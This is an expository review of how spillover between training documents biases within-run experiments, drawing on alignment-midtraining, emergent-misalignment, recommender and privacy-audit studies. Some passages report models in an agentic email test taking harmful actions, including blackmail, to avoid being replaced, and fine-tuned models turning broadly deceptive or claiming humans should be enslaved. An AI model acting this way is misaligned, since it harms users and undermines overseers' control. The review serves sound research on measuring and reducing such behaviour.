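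In the developer's experiment, both groups of documents describe good conduct, which may in itself improve the model. That shared effect cancels out when the developer compares the groups, which is fine because the developer isn't trying to measure it. But if 10,000 explanations make the model more thoughtful about conduct in general, that gain cancels out too, even though it is part of what the developer wants to measure.

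### Documents that give reasons

A method from Anthropic is closer to the developer's treatment. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a model spec, which is a developer's written account of how its model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations.

In their simplest demonstration, the researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that explained preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions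 on political questions. The effects were weaker in models trained on the documents but not fine-tuned on the cheese conversations.

The explanations changed what the models learned from other texts that contained no explanation. This is consistent with the gradient account, because earlier documents change the parameters from which every later step starts. So an explanation in a treated document could also change what the model learns from a control document. After training on an explanation of why it should admit a wrong date, the model might treat a plain description of admitting a coding error as another case of the same principle.

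The researchers also used a test in which the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and could do harm to prevent this. Training on documents about the spec and then fine-tuning on simple one-turn conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither stage alone lowered the rate nearly as much. OpenAI's runs had no fine-tuning on good conduct, and its documents were fictional scenarios rather than a spec with reasons. Its null result on agentic tests is therefore weak evidence that alignment documents in general have only local effects.

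Another comparison is close to the developer's experiment but uses separate runs. The researchers wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, one added reasons, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour. The researchers also counted how often the models twisted a safety rule to justify harm. In one model, reasons cut this from 20 to 2 percent and subrules cut it to 12 percent, so on this measure reasons helped more than the same amount of extra text. If the researchers had given reasons for only some of the rules in a single run, a model that learned not to twist those rules would probably have twisted the others less often too.

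Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found both narrow and wide effects in the same family of models. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts that resembled their tests, in which the assistant never took the unethical option. This reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment in a broader automated audit.

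Training data that was much less like the tests had wider effects. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the audit. In another experiment, the researchers used stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The improvement persisted when the researchers followed training on constitution documents with reinforcement learning.

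These two Anthropic studies suggest that adding reasons, as the developer does, is the kind of change most likely to affect the control group.

The effect of alignment documents has limits. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships under a charter. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about the whole charter, then fine-tuned them on decisions that demonstrated five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five fully, but on the other two the largest model complied 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model trained on unrelated documents instead. In a 27-billion-parameter model the figures were 37 and 26 percent. In a second setting, an invented programming language, the models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning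 on the other rules continued. If training on some rules lowers compliance with others, a comparison within the run would exaggerate the effect of the treatment.

The same team found that a very small treated share can change behaviour on a whole task. After fine-tuning on 8,192 decisions that fitted both the charter and the pursuit of profit, the charter-trained model followed the charter in 90 percent of test cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of those decisions, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 percent. The model would presumably have followed the charter about as often in test cases that resembled the 164 as in cases that resembled the rest, because it had changed how it made the decision in general.

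### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known case of wide spread is emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved. The fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the team had selected and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

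When the team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The two sets of training texts were nearly identical, so no measure of shared wording would have predicted that the effect of only one set would spread.

Many teams have since produced the effect with other data, including bad medical and financial advice, but its size varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open models they tested, only two showed it in both of two runs, and each of those had more than 200 billion parameters. The researchers also saved copies of the models during fine-tuning. By the last copy before misalignment appeared, the models had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. Spillover can therefore appear after most of the direct effect, so an early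 copy may give a cleaner comparison than the finished model.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They excluded test questions from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly changed. Their score runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible behaviour. The average over all datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, and scores had no clear relation to model size. Both extremes need some caution, because Ministral also lost general ability, which can look like misalignment, and the fine-tuning method may have been less effective on Qwen's unusual architecture. Even so, experimenters can't assume that a spillover estimate from one model applies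 to another.

The effect also varied by outcome, so the same control documents could be nearly free of spillover on one outcome and badly affected on another. In Gemma-4-31B, the score for deception was 0.425, while the scores for made-up facts, flattery and discrimination were all below 0.02.

### Local and global spread

Spillover is local if it fades as documents become less similar. A developer can then group similar documents into clusters, treat either all or none of each cluster, and expect little spillover between clusters. If training on the treated documents instead changes something the model uses for every prompt, the spillover is global and affects every control document in the run.

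Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is local, meaning that it is stronger on prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on the training data and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each prompt was from the training data's average. Prompts closer to that average drew worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well the method predicts answers to single prompts, since the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the model layer with the best result. Rewriting advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

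A cluster confines local spread only if the developer groups documents by the right kind of similarity. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated similarity of topic from similarity of task by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one of the 12 combinations and tested it on all of them. Misalignment usually stayed strong when the topic changed and weakened when the task changed, although it spread strongly between advice and tutoring.

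The same pattern appeared in an artificial language, which allowed exact control over similarity. After training on one topic, the share of "misaligned" answers on the same task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five topics, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training topic. On the three least similar tasks, it rose by 0 to 21 points.

This is a problem for grouping the developer's documents by topic, the most obvious method, because the model's task is the same in all 400 topics, to behave well towards a user and know why. If the effect of explanations spreads as the effect of bad advice does, spillover between topic clusters would be heavy. Grouping by task would reduce it, but a collection like this one may contain only a handful of distinct tasks.

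Evidence for global spread comes from research on what changes inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an account in which training data is evidence about the kind of author the model is imitating. On this account, competent but harmful code is evidence of a malicious author, and this affects the model's output in all contexts. In one 14-billion-parameter model, blocking a small set of directions in its internal activity during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding the same directions to the original model produced it.

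Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that one such direction explains all cases. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but the medical direction was unrelated to the one from insecure code (cosine −0.04). Removing the code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. These results count against a single direction controlling bad behaviour, but are compatible with several broad changes, each affecting some prompts more than others.

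Good conduct may spread more widely than bad. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned models again on good answers from a single combination of topic and task. Almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero on a test covering 29 topics. They suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may have made them easier to repair than to corrupt. That can't fully explain the difference, because the documents about aligned AI also spread further than those about misaligned AI in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, which had received no safety training when the researchers tested them.

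Alignment documents probably have both an effect that fades with distance and one that treated and control documents share. Suitable clusters can confine only the first. For explanations of good conduct, the shared effect could well be the larger one, in which case a small difference between the groups would be poor evidence that the explanations don't work.

### What separate runs leave open

Comparing separate runs can show that spillover exists. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the textbook questions in any run, so the 34-point improvement on them came from documents about other questions, apart from chance differences between runs. The amount of spillover is harder to predict when a developer treats half of the documents in one run, because these studies mostly compared treating all of the documents with treating none.

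Halving the number of treated documents may not halve the spillover. When the same researchers added aligned documents only at the very end of training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, the model chose misaligned actions 15.2 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when they added documents throughout training. Documents may have a larger effect when they come later in training, but the result makes it doubtful that leaving half the documents untreated would keep the control group free of spillover.

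Another difference is that the textbook questions had no documents of their own, while each of the developer's control documents still describes good conduct. Those descriptions could leave less for the explanations to improve, or they could make the explanations more effective, as in the cheese experiment. The studies of emergent misalignment are even less comparable because they used a separate fine-tuning stage devoted to the treated examples, whereas treated documents make up only a small share of a large run.

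*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* studies memorization, but its design could settle this question. The experimenters assigned documents to treatment by coin flip and compared their treated run with AI2's untreated one. They also had a second untreated run with the data in a different order. None of the alignment studies combined these elements. A developer using this design with alignment documents could compare the control documents' scores in the treated run with their scores in an untreated run, and use the two untreated runs to judge how much of the difference was due to chance.

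## Choosing the effect to estimate and working out the bias

Whether spillover makes a within-run comparison misleading depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Suppose a publisher asks whether a model can recite a novel because its developer trained it on the full text. The answer depends on what the model would do if the developer had left out only that text and kept everything else, including the reviews and fan pages that quote it. This is a direct effect, which is what researchers studying memorization usually want to estimate. The developer with 20,000 documents, who may explain all of them, needs the total effect, which a within-run comparison can get badly wrong even when it estimates the direct effect correctly.

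König and colleagues define the developer's kind of effect for a whole training recipe, meaning everything about a run that the developer controls. The effect is the expected outcome under the changed recipe minus the expected outcome under the original. Explaining all the documents changes the recipe.

A developer may also want to estimate an effect between these two. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) distinguishes the policy an experimenter asks about from the random assignment used in the experiment. If the developer can explain only 70 percent of the documents, the relevant comparison is between a run with a random 70 percent explained and a run with none explained.

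The names of these effects vary between studies, so readers need to check the definitions. In *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), "global average treatment effect" and "total treatment effect" both mean the comparison of treating everyone with treating no one. In *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015), a total effect compares treated people under one policy for assigning treatment with untreated people under another, so its size depends on which two policies the researcher picks.

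### A linear model of the bias

A simple model shows how far apart the direct and total effects can be. For each document,

outcome = a + d × own treatment + s × [(1 − λ) × treated share of own cluster + λ × treated share overall]

Own treatment is 1 if the document has an explanation and 0 if it doesn't. The cluster here is the 50 documents on the same topic, although for now the developer randomizes documents one at a time. Both shares leave out the document itself. The other letters stand for fixed numbers:

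- a is the outcome when no document has an explanation.
- d is the direct effect.
- s is the spillover that a document receives when all the others have explanations.
- λ (lambda) is the fraction of that spillover that comes from the collection as a whole rather than from the document's own cluster.

Economists use models of this form to study peer influence. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (Hu, Li and Wager, 2021) gives the example of a farmer whose decision to buy insurance depends on whether the farmer attended a training session and on the share of the farmer's friends who did.

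If the developer explains every document, both shares are 1, so the bracket is 1 and the average outcome is a + d + s. If the developer explains none, the average outcome is a. The total effect is the difference between these, d + s.

Now suppose the developer explains a random half. On average, half of an explained document's neighbours have explanations, both in its cluster and in the whole collection. The same is true of a control document's neighbours. The bracket therefore averages one half in both groups:

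treated average = a + d + s/2

control average = a + s/2

difference = d

Spillover raises the treated and untreated averages by the same amount, s, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The comparison therefore underestimates the total effect by s.

In the running example, suppose d is 2 percentage points, s is 8 and λ is 0.25, and the model shows the right conduct on 60 percent of test prompts when no document has an explanation.

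| Run | Explained documents | Unexplained documents |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | – | 60% |
| Explanations in a random half | 66% | 64% |
| Explanations in all documents | 70% | – |

The developer would see a gain of 2 points, but explaining everything would gain 10. If 20,000 explanations were worth writing only for a gain of at least 5 points, the developer would wrongly drop the idea. The value of λ affects neither number, although it matters when a developer treats whole clusters.

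Adding more documents wouldn't remove the bias. If outcomes vary between documents with a standard deviation of 20 points, the usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 2.6 points. With ten times as many documents, the interval would be narrower but still centred on 2 points.

Treating fewer documents doesn't help either. With explanations in a tenth of the documents, the control average is 60.8 percent, close to what it would be without any explanations. But the documents with explanations also receive less spillover, so their average is 62.8 percent and the difference is still 2 points.

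A single explanation raises the outcome of its own document by 2 points, that of each of the other 49 documents on the topic by about 0.12 points, and that of every other document in the collection by about 0.0001 points, which is far too little to detect. The gains for other documents add up to 8 points, four times the gain for the document itself.

Hu and colleagues define the average indirect effect as this kind of sum. They prove that if treatment is assigned to each unit independently at random, the direct and indirect effects add up to the rate at which the average outcome rises with the probability of treatment. In the example, raising that probability from 50 to 51 percent would raise the average over all documents by 0.1 points. The theorem doesn't require a linear model, but in a linear model the rate is the same at every probability, so the rate at 50 percent is enough to work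 out the total effect.

### What the linear model leaves out

Karwa and colleagues prove that once a researcher specifies how other units' treatments affect a unit's outcome, they can split any pattern of outcomes into three parts. One depends on the unit's own treatment, one on the treatment of others, and one on the interaction between them. The linear model sets the interaction to zero and assumes that spillover grows in proportion to the treated share.

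An interaction is likely when outcomes are close to a ceiling. A model that has already learned the reasons for good conduct from other documents gains less from another explanation. Suppose an explanation adds 3 points to its own document's outcome when no other document has one, 2 points when half do and 1 point when all do. A half-treated run would still show a difference of 2 points, but the total effect would be 9 points rather than 10. If the effect followed a different curve, the total could be much larger or smaller, and we couldn't tell from the difference between the two groups.

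The developer can't avoid such assumptions by looking only at topics where every document happened to receive explanations, because there will almost certainly be none. If a coin flip decides each document's treatment, the chance that all 50 documents on a topic receive explanations is about one in a quadrillion, and there are only 400 topics. Even if this happened for one topic, about half the other documents in the run would have no explanations. Karwa and colleagues show more generally that, with ordinary randomization and no model of the outcomes, the number of units needed to estimate a total effect can grow exponentially with the number of others that affect each unit. A developer who wants the total effect therefore has to assume a model or assign treatment in some other way.

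### When the comparison overstates the effect or reverses it

Spillover makes an effect look smaller if the treatment helps untreated documents as well as treated ones, but in other cases it can make the effect look larger. The following invented cases use the same linear model, with all figures in percentage points.

| Treatment | d | s | Estimate | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
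| Labelling documents as reliable | 5 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Cutting background passages | 2 | −5 | 2 | −3 |
| Replacing examples with explanations | −2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |

A negative s makes the estimate too high. Suppose the developer labels half of the documents as reliable. The model may learn to rely more on labelled text and less on unlabelled text. In the table's example, outcomes rise by 3 points for labelled documents and fall by 2 for unlabelled ones, so the difference is 5. If the developer labelled everything, the label would no longer distinguish documents, and most of the gain would disappear.

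If d and s have opposite signs and s is larger in size, the estimate has the wrong sign. This could happen if the developer cuts background passages to get to the point sooner. The model might learn the conduct covered in each shortened document slightly better, while still learning the background from the documents left whole. In a half-treated run, outcomes might fall by 0.5 points for the shortened documents and by 2.5 for the others, so shortening would appear to help. Shortening every document would remove the background entirely, and the average would fall by 3 points.

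The developer can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the developer keeps every document at its original length, so that each explanation replaces a worked example. The model loses an example of the conduct that document covers but gains a reason that applies to the conduct in all the documents. Outcomes rise by 1 point for the changed documents and by 3 for the unchanged ones. The developer would conclude that the explanations do harm, although adding them everywhere would raise outcomes by 4 points.

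These mechanisms are plausible but unproven, though negative spillover did occur between the rules of Baines and colleagues' invented programming language. An experimenter should therefore have a reason to expect spillover of a particular sign before calling a within-run estimate a lower bound.

### When the comparison recovers the direct effect

Under the linear model, the comparison recovers d, the effect that a study of memorization needs. But real training isn't linear, and the direct effect may depend on which other documents the developer treated. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, deal with this by averaging. They take one possible assignment, change a single unit's treatment while holding the others fixed, and record the change in that unit's outcome. They average this change over all units and then over all the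 assignments the experiment could have produced. The result, the "expected average treatment effect", is an average direct effect.

Sävje and colleagues prove that the usual difference between group averages approaches this effect as the experiment grows, even if nobody knows which units affect which, as long as interference is limited. Specifically, the average number of links per unit must grow more slowly than the number of units, where two units are linked if some unit's treatment affects both. They also warn that ordinary confidence intervals may be too narrow, because these intervals ignore the loss of precision that interference can cause.

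A training run doesn't meet this condition, because the shared parameters link every pair of documents. Without the condition, no design can guarantee that the estimate converges for all possible outcomes. But Sävje and colleagues suggest that the estimate may still converge if units' effects on one another become small enough.

They also show that the method of randomization can hide a direct effect. Suppose each unit's outcome equals the number of treated units in the experiment. Treating a unit then raises its own outcome by 1 if the other units' treatments stay the same. But if the experimenter always treats exactly half the units, every unit has the same outcome, and the difference between treated and control units is zero. This happens because each treated unit has one fewer treated neighbour than each control unit, which offsets the direct effect.

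This error is small in the developer's experiment. If the developer explains exactly 25 documents on each topic, an explained document has 24 explained neighbours on its topic and a control document has 25, which lowers the estimate from 2 points to about 1.9.

The bias can be severe when clusters are small. To improve precision, experimenters often match similar units in pairs and treat one of each pair. Suppose the developer did this with near-identical documents, and each cluster was just one pair. Every control document would have an explained partner, and no explained document would. With the same d, s and λ, the estimate would be 2 − 6 = −4 points, although the direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 10. Matching similar documents can therefore make a within-run experiment much worse. Sävje and colleagues' result for paired designs requires that units rarely affect their own partners.

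### A stability condition for training runs

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions suited to training runs. A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The standard way to test such an attack is to train hundreds or thousands of models with and without given texts. The one-run method uses less compute. It trains a single model on a random selection of the test texts, then compares the attack's scores for the included texts with its scores for those left out.

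Even and colleagues treat the one-run method as a randomized trial with interference. The treatment is including a text in training, and the outcome is the attack's score, such as the negative of the model's loss on the text. Their target is the effect of including one text while the others remain as the random draw left them, so it is a direct effect. They don't try to limit which texts interfere, only how much one text can change the model, using two numbers:

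- α is the most that replacing one training text can change the model's expected loss on a new text from the same source.
- β is the most that replacing one training text can change the loss on any other text in the training set.

Let n be the number of randomized texts, and let losses lie between 0 and 1. Even and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − Ce^(−t),

|estimate − direct effect| ≤ K√t × (1/√n + α√n + β√n)

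where C and K are constants and t sets the level of confidence. The term 1/√n is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the experiment grows. The other two terms come from interference and grow with n unless α and β shrink fast enough. For the estimate to converge on the direct effect, both must become small compared with 1/√n. With 20,000 documents, 1/√n is about 0.007.

It is unclear whether large language models meet these conditions. For some simpler training problems, α is about one divided by the number of training texts, which is small enough. Similar results exist for neural networks, but only if the loss function is smooth and training stops early. The value of β is zero if the model fits its training data perfectly. A language model that reads most texts only once is far from a perfect fit, so β would have to be small for another reason, presumably because one text among billions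 hardly changes the parameters. Even and colleagues found that one-run and many-run results nearly coincided in simulations with linear regression. Their main experiments on language models addressed a different problem, in which nobody had randomized the texts.

Even if the conditions hold, the comparison doesn't give the total effect, because limiting the influence of one text does little to limit the combined influence of thousands. Suppose all 8 points of spillover in the running example came from the collection as a whole, so that λ is 1. Each explanation would then raise every other document's outcome by 0.0004 points, or 0.000004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying by √n, which is about 141, gives roughly 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points, before the constants. Interference would therefore barely disturb the estimate of the direct effect. The developer would measure that 2-point effect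 very precisely but miss the 8 points of spillover.

More generally, if each of n documents contributes s/n to the spillover, interference adds only about s/√n to the bound. That term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the total spillover remains s.

### Recommender tests that share training data

The closest industrial precedent is the kind of test Jeunen simulated, in which competing recommendation algorithms learn from the pooled records of all users. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) gives the example of a video platform that ranks videos by how likely viewers are to finish them and how long they are likely to watch. If one algorithm gives more weight to watching time, it recommends more long videos. Records of those viewings enter the pool and change the predictions both algorithms use.

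Si proposes weighting each record by the estimated probability that it came from one group or the other, and training on the weighted data. The weights can recover the data that each algorithm would have produced on its own. But this requires training a separate model on weighted data for each algorithm, and a within-run experiment has only one model.

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias". In its model, a user's outcome depends on the algorithm the user sees and on the data that other users' algorithms generate. If both algorithms benefit equally from a given piece of data, the bias from randomizing individual users is minus the spillover term, as in the linear model above. If one algorithm benefits more, the bias also depends on that difference.

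They then simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items over 100 periods and tested four algorithms in pairs. In the worst cases, sharing data exaggerated the rate at which users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. The error often shrank as the share of users assigned to the algorithm grew. In the linear model, the treated group's average similarly gets closer to its value under full treatment as the treated share rises.

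Brennan and colleagues also analysed a real test on a large recommender system. The company had randomized whole countries, and the new algorithm promoted recently published content. In control countries, users watched more recent content if their tastes overlapped more with those of treated countries. Such overlap made almost no difference in treated countries, so the influence ran mainly from treated to control countries. This would make the new algorithm's effect on the viewing of recent content look too small. The analysis compares countries before and during the test, and Brennan and colleagues say it isn't rigorous proof. It also doesn't show how large the bias was, because the company never measured the total effect.

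A company choosing between two algorithms may only need to know which is better, not by how much. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) works out when pooled data gives the wrong answer. It studies algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards. An algorithm's regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. To keep regret low, an algorithm has to explore by trying options that look worse, but not too often.

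A greedy algorithm chooses the option with the best average so far. Running alone, it can settle on a poor option after a few unlucky results, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A well-balanced algorithm explores just enough that its regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of T. When the two share data, the greedy algorithm benefits from the other's exploration, as in Jeunen's simulation, and its expected regret stays below a constant. The other algorithm still loses reward by exploring, so its regret still grows at least as fast as log T. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, although it would do far worse if the company gave it to everyone.

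Li and colleagues also prove that, for two common families of algorithms, the comparison keeps the right sign when the worse algorithm explores too much, because that algorithm keeps exploring too much whether or not it shares data. The errors of a shared-data test therefore depend on why the worse algorithm performs worse.

The greedy algorithm resembles the shortened documents in the earlier example, which did well because other documents still supplied the background. But a recommender's choices determine what data it collects next, while a developer fixes the documents before training. A developer therefore can't use the size of the bias in recommender tests to predict its size in a training run.

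Li and colleagues propose a check based on the overall average. The company gradually assigns more users to the algorithm that looks better, and if the average outcome over all users then gets worse, the comparison may have the wrong sign. This works in the linear model because the average over all documents is a + (d + s) × the treated share. As the treated share rises, the average moves in the direction of the total effect, even when the difference between the groups has the opposite sign. With shortened documents, the difference favours shortening by 2 points, but the overall average falls by 1.5 points when the developer shortens half the documents and by 3 when the developer shortens all of them. The check requires outcomes at more than one treated share, from separate runs or from clusters with different saturations in the same run.

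## Using documents built to have little in common

In the linear model, a comparison within one run estimates both the direct and the total effect if s, the spillover term, is zero. A developer can't change s for a collection that already exists. But researchers who choose their own documents can write them so that training on one teaches a model almost nothing about the others. Suppose each of 1,000 documents gives a random twelve-digit number for a different invented person. Learning one of these numbers doesn't help a model produce the other 999.

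Documents made of random text have the least in common. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) used 100 passages of 256 tokens from web content newer than the models' training data. The researchers checked that each passage overlapped with that data by fewer than 50 characters, then made 100 more texts by shuffling the tokens within each passage. The shuffled texts kept the originals' vocabulary but had little or no structure a model could predict.

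Shuffled text looks nothing like ordinary training data, so researchers also use more realistic test texts. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), a language model writes unique texts that resemble the emails in the fine-tuning data. The experimenters varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks improbable tokens, from 0.8 to 3. Raising the temperature makes the texts less realistic but more independent, and at an infinitely high temperature they would be uniformly random tokens. Researchers call inserted test texts of all these kinds *canaries*.

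### Auditing privacy in one run

Much of the theory of canaries comes from privacy research. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result of training. A training method has ε-differential privacy if replacing one example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Developers usually achieve this by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to every update. A mistake in the proof or the code can break the guarantee, so auditors test it, traditionally with hundreds or thousands of training runs, some with a chosen example and some without it.

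Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that a single training run is enough for a valid privacy audit. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor examines the model and guesses which canaries went in, abstaining where the evidence is weak. If the training method is ε-differentially private, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 88 percent for an ε of 2.

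A higher success rate is evidence of a larger ε. If an auditor gets 800 of 1,000 guesses right, setting the formula equal to 80 percent gives an ε of about 1.39. After allowing for lucky guesses, the auditor can report with 95 percent confidence that ε is at least 1.25.

This is a within-run experiment in which the treatment is including a canary, and Even and colleagues' error bound applies to this design. Interference between canaries does less harm here than in most such experiments. It can make guessing harder, so the auditor may report too small an ε, but the reported value is still a valid lower bound. A developer who wants to measure the size of an effect has no similar guarantee.

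### Interference between canaries

In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) prove that there are exactly three reasons why the bound from one run can fall short of the true ε, even when the auditor chooses canaries and guesses as well as possible. The training method may expose only a few examples, so the auditor has to guess about many others that it protected. It may expose examples only rarely, so a single run will probably miss it. Or its output may mix the effects of many examples, which is interference.

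Their example of interference is an algorithm that reports only whether the number of included examples is odd or even. Someone who knows the coin flips for 999 of 1,000 examples can work out the last one with certainty, so the algorithm has no differential privacy. But an auditor who knows none of the flips can't guess any single flip better than chance.

Auditors can remove interference completely by inserting artificial gradients instead of texts. Each canary's gradient is zero for every parameter except one, and no two canaries use the same parameter. The dot product of any two gradients is therefore zero, so a training step on one canary has no direct effect on the other. No real document has such a gradient, and the auditor needs access to the training process to insert one. The method also allows only one canary per parameter.

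Keinan and colleagues found that a little interference can be worth accepting. They audited a small training process with 1,000 parameters and an ε of 2. The audit gave an average lower bound of 0.49 with one canary per parameter and 0.62 with eight. The extra canaries gave the auditor more chances to make a confident guess. With still more canaries, the harm from interference outweighed this benefit.

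They also propose an adaptive audit, in which the auditor learns after each guess whether that canary was included. Suppose three canaries share a parameter, and the auditor can tell from the total that two were included. If the auditor then learns that the first two were, it follows that the third was not. In a simplified test with a single training step, the ordinary audit got worse beyond five canaries per parameter, while the adaptive audit kept improving. An experimenter who assigned the treatments already knows them all, and can similarly account for the other documents' treatments when analysing each outcome. In a language model, however, the experimenter first has to find out which documents affect which others.

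Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, describe an audit as sending bits through a noisy channel. Each coin flip is a bit that goes in, training is the channel, and the auditor's guess is the bit that comes out. With interference, a guess depends on other coin flips as well as its own. Write Bᵢ for the coin flip of canary i, Gᵢ for the guess about it, and B₋ᵢ for all the other flips. Mutual information, I, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They prove that

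I(Bᵢ; Gᵢ) ≤ I(Bᵢ; Gᵢ | B₋ᵢ)

The left side is how much information the guess gives about its own coin flip, and the right side is how much it would give to someone who also knew all the other flips. The two are equal only if the guess doesn't depend on the other flips, so with interference even the best possible guesser can't reach the lowest error rate the privacy guarantee allows.

Interference can also make the average less precise, because guesses may be wrong together. If an auditor makes 1,000 independent guesses and 20 percent are wrong, the standard error of that rate is about 1.3 percentage points. If the guesses are always right or wrong in groups of ten, the standard error is 4 points, the same as for 100 independent guesses. Xiang and colleagues conclude that one run is enough only if it contains at least as many independent sources of random noise as canaries, and enough canaries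 for a precise average.

They call avoiding interference an "unquestioned design principle", which seems to conflict with the gain from eight canaries per parameter. But they compare the same number of guesses with and without interference, whereas Keinan and colleagues fix the number of parameters and let the auditor add canaries and abstain on most of them. An experimenter who wants the average effect on all documents can't leave out the doubtful ones, so avoiding interference is the safer rule for within-run experiments.

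### Random insertions with an unmodified twin

The most thorough use of this approach in language models is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a set of open models made for research on memorization. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for some smaller sets. They also removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched an inserted text. The insertions changed only 0.08 percent of the tokens in the smaller training set and 0.016 percent in the larger one.

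For each of these models, the researchers trained a second model in the same way but without the insertions. Any difference between the two models on the control texts is an estimate of spillover. The extra training was manageable at this scale, since training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took 7,620 hours of processor time.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether one type of insertion affected another. They trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one type: copyright texts, privacy texts or benchmark questions. Each matched the model with all the insertions on its own type of text. This suggests that book passages, for example, had little effect on the memorization of benchmark questions. The experiment doesn't test whether one biography affected another, but the comparison with the unmodified twins shows that spillover within a type did occur.

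| Inserted texts | Result on control texts of the same kind, compared with the unmodified twin |
|---|---|
| Questions about sentences with missing words (ELLie) | Accuracy rose from almost 0 to more than 50 percent |
| Biographies of invented people | The model assigned the texts higher probabilities |
| General-knowledge questions (PopQA) | Small improvement |
| Questions about what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | Accuracy fell |

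The ELLie result came from shared wording. Many of its examples have the same first sentence and differ only in the question that follows, so random assignment put near-copies in both groups. These near-copies had passed the researchers' duplicate check. A comparison only within the run would have missed the control group's large gain. Wei and colleagues conclude that these texts are unsuitable for their main analysis. In WinoGrande the spillover was harmful, so a comparison within the run would exaggerate the benefit of inserting the questions.

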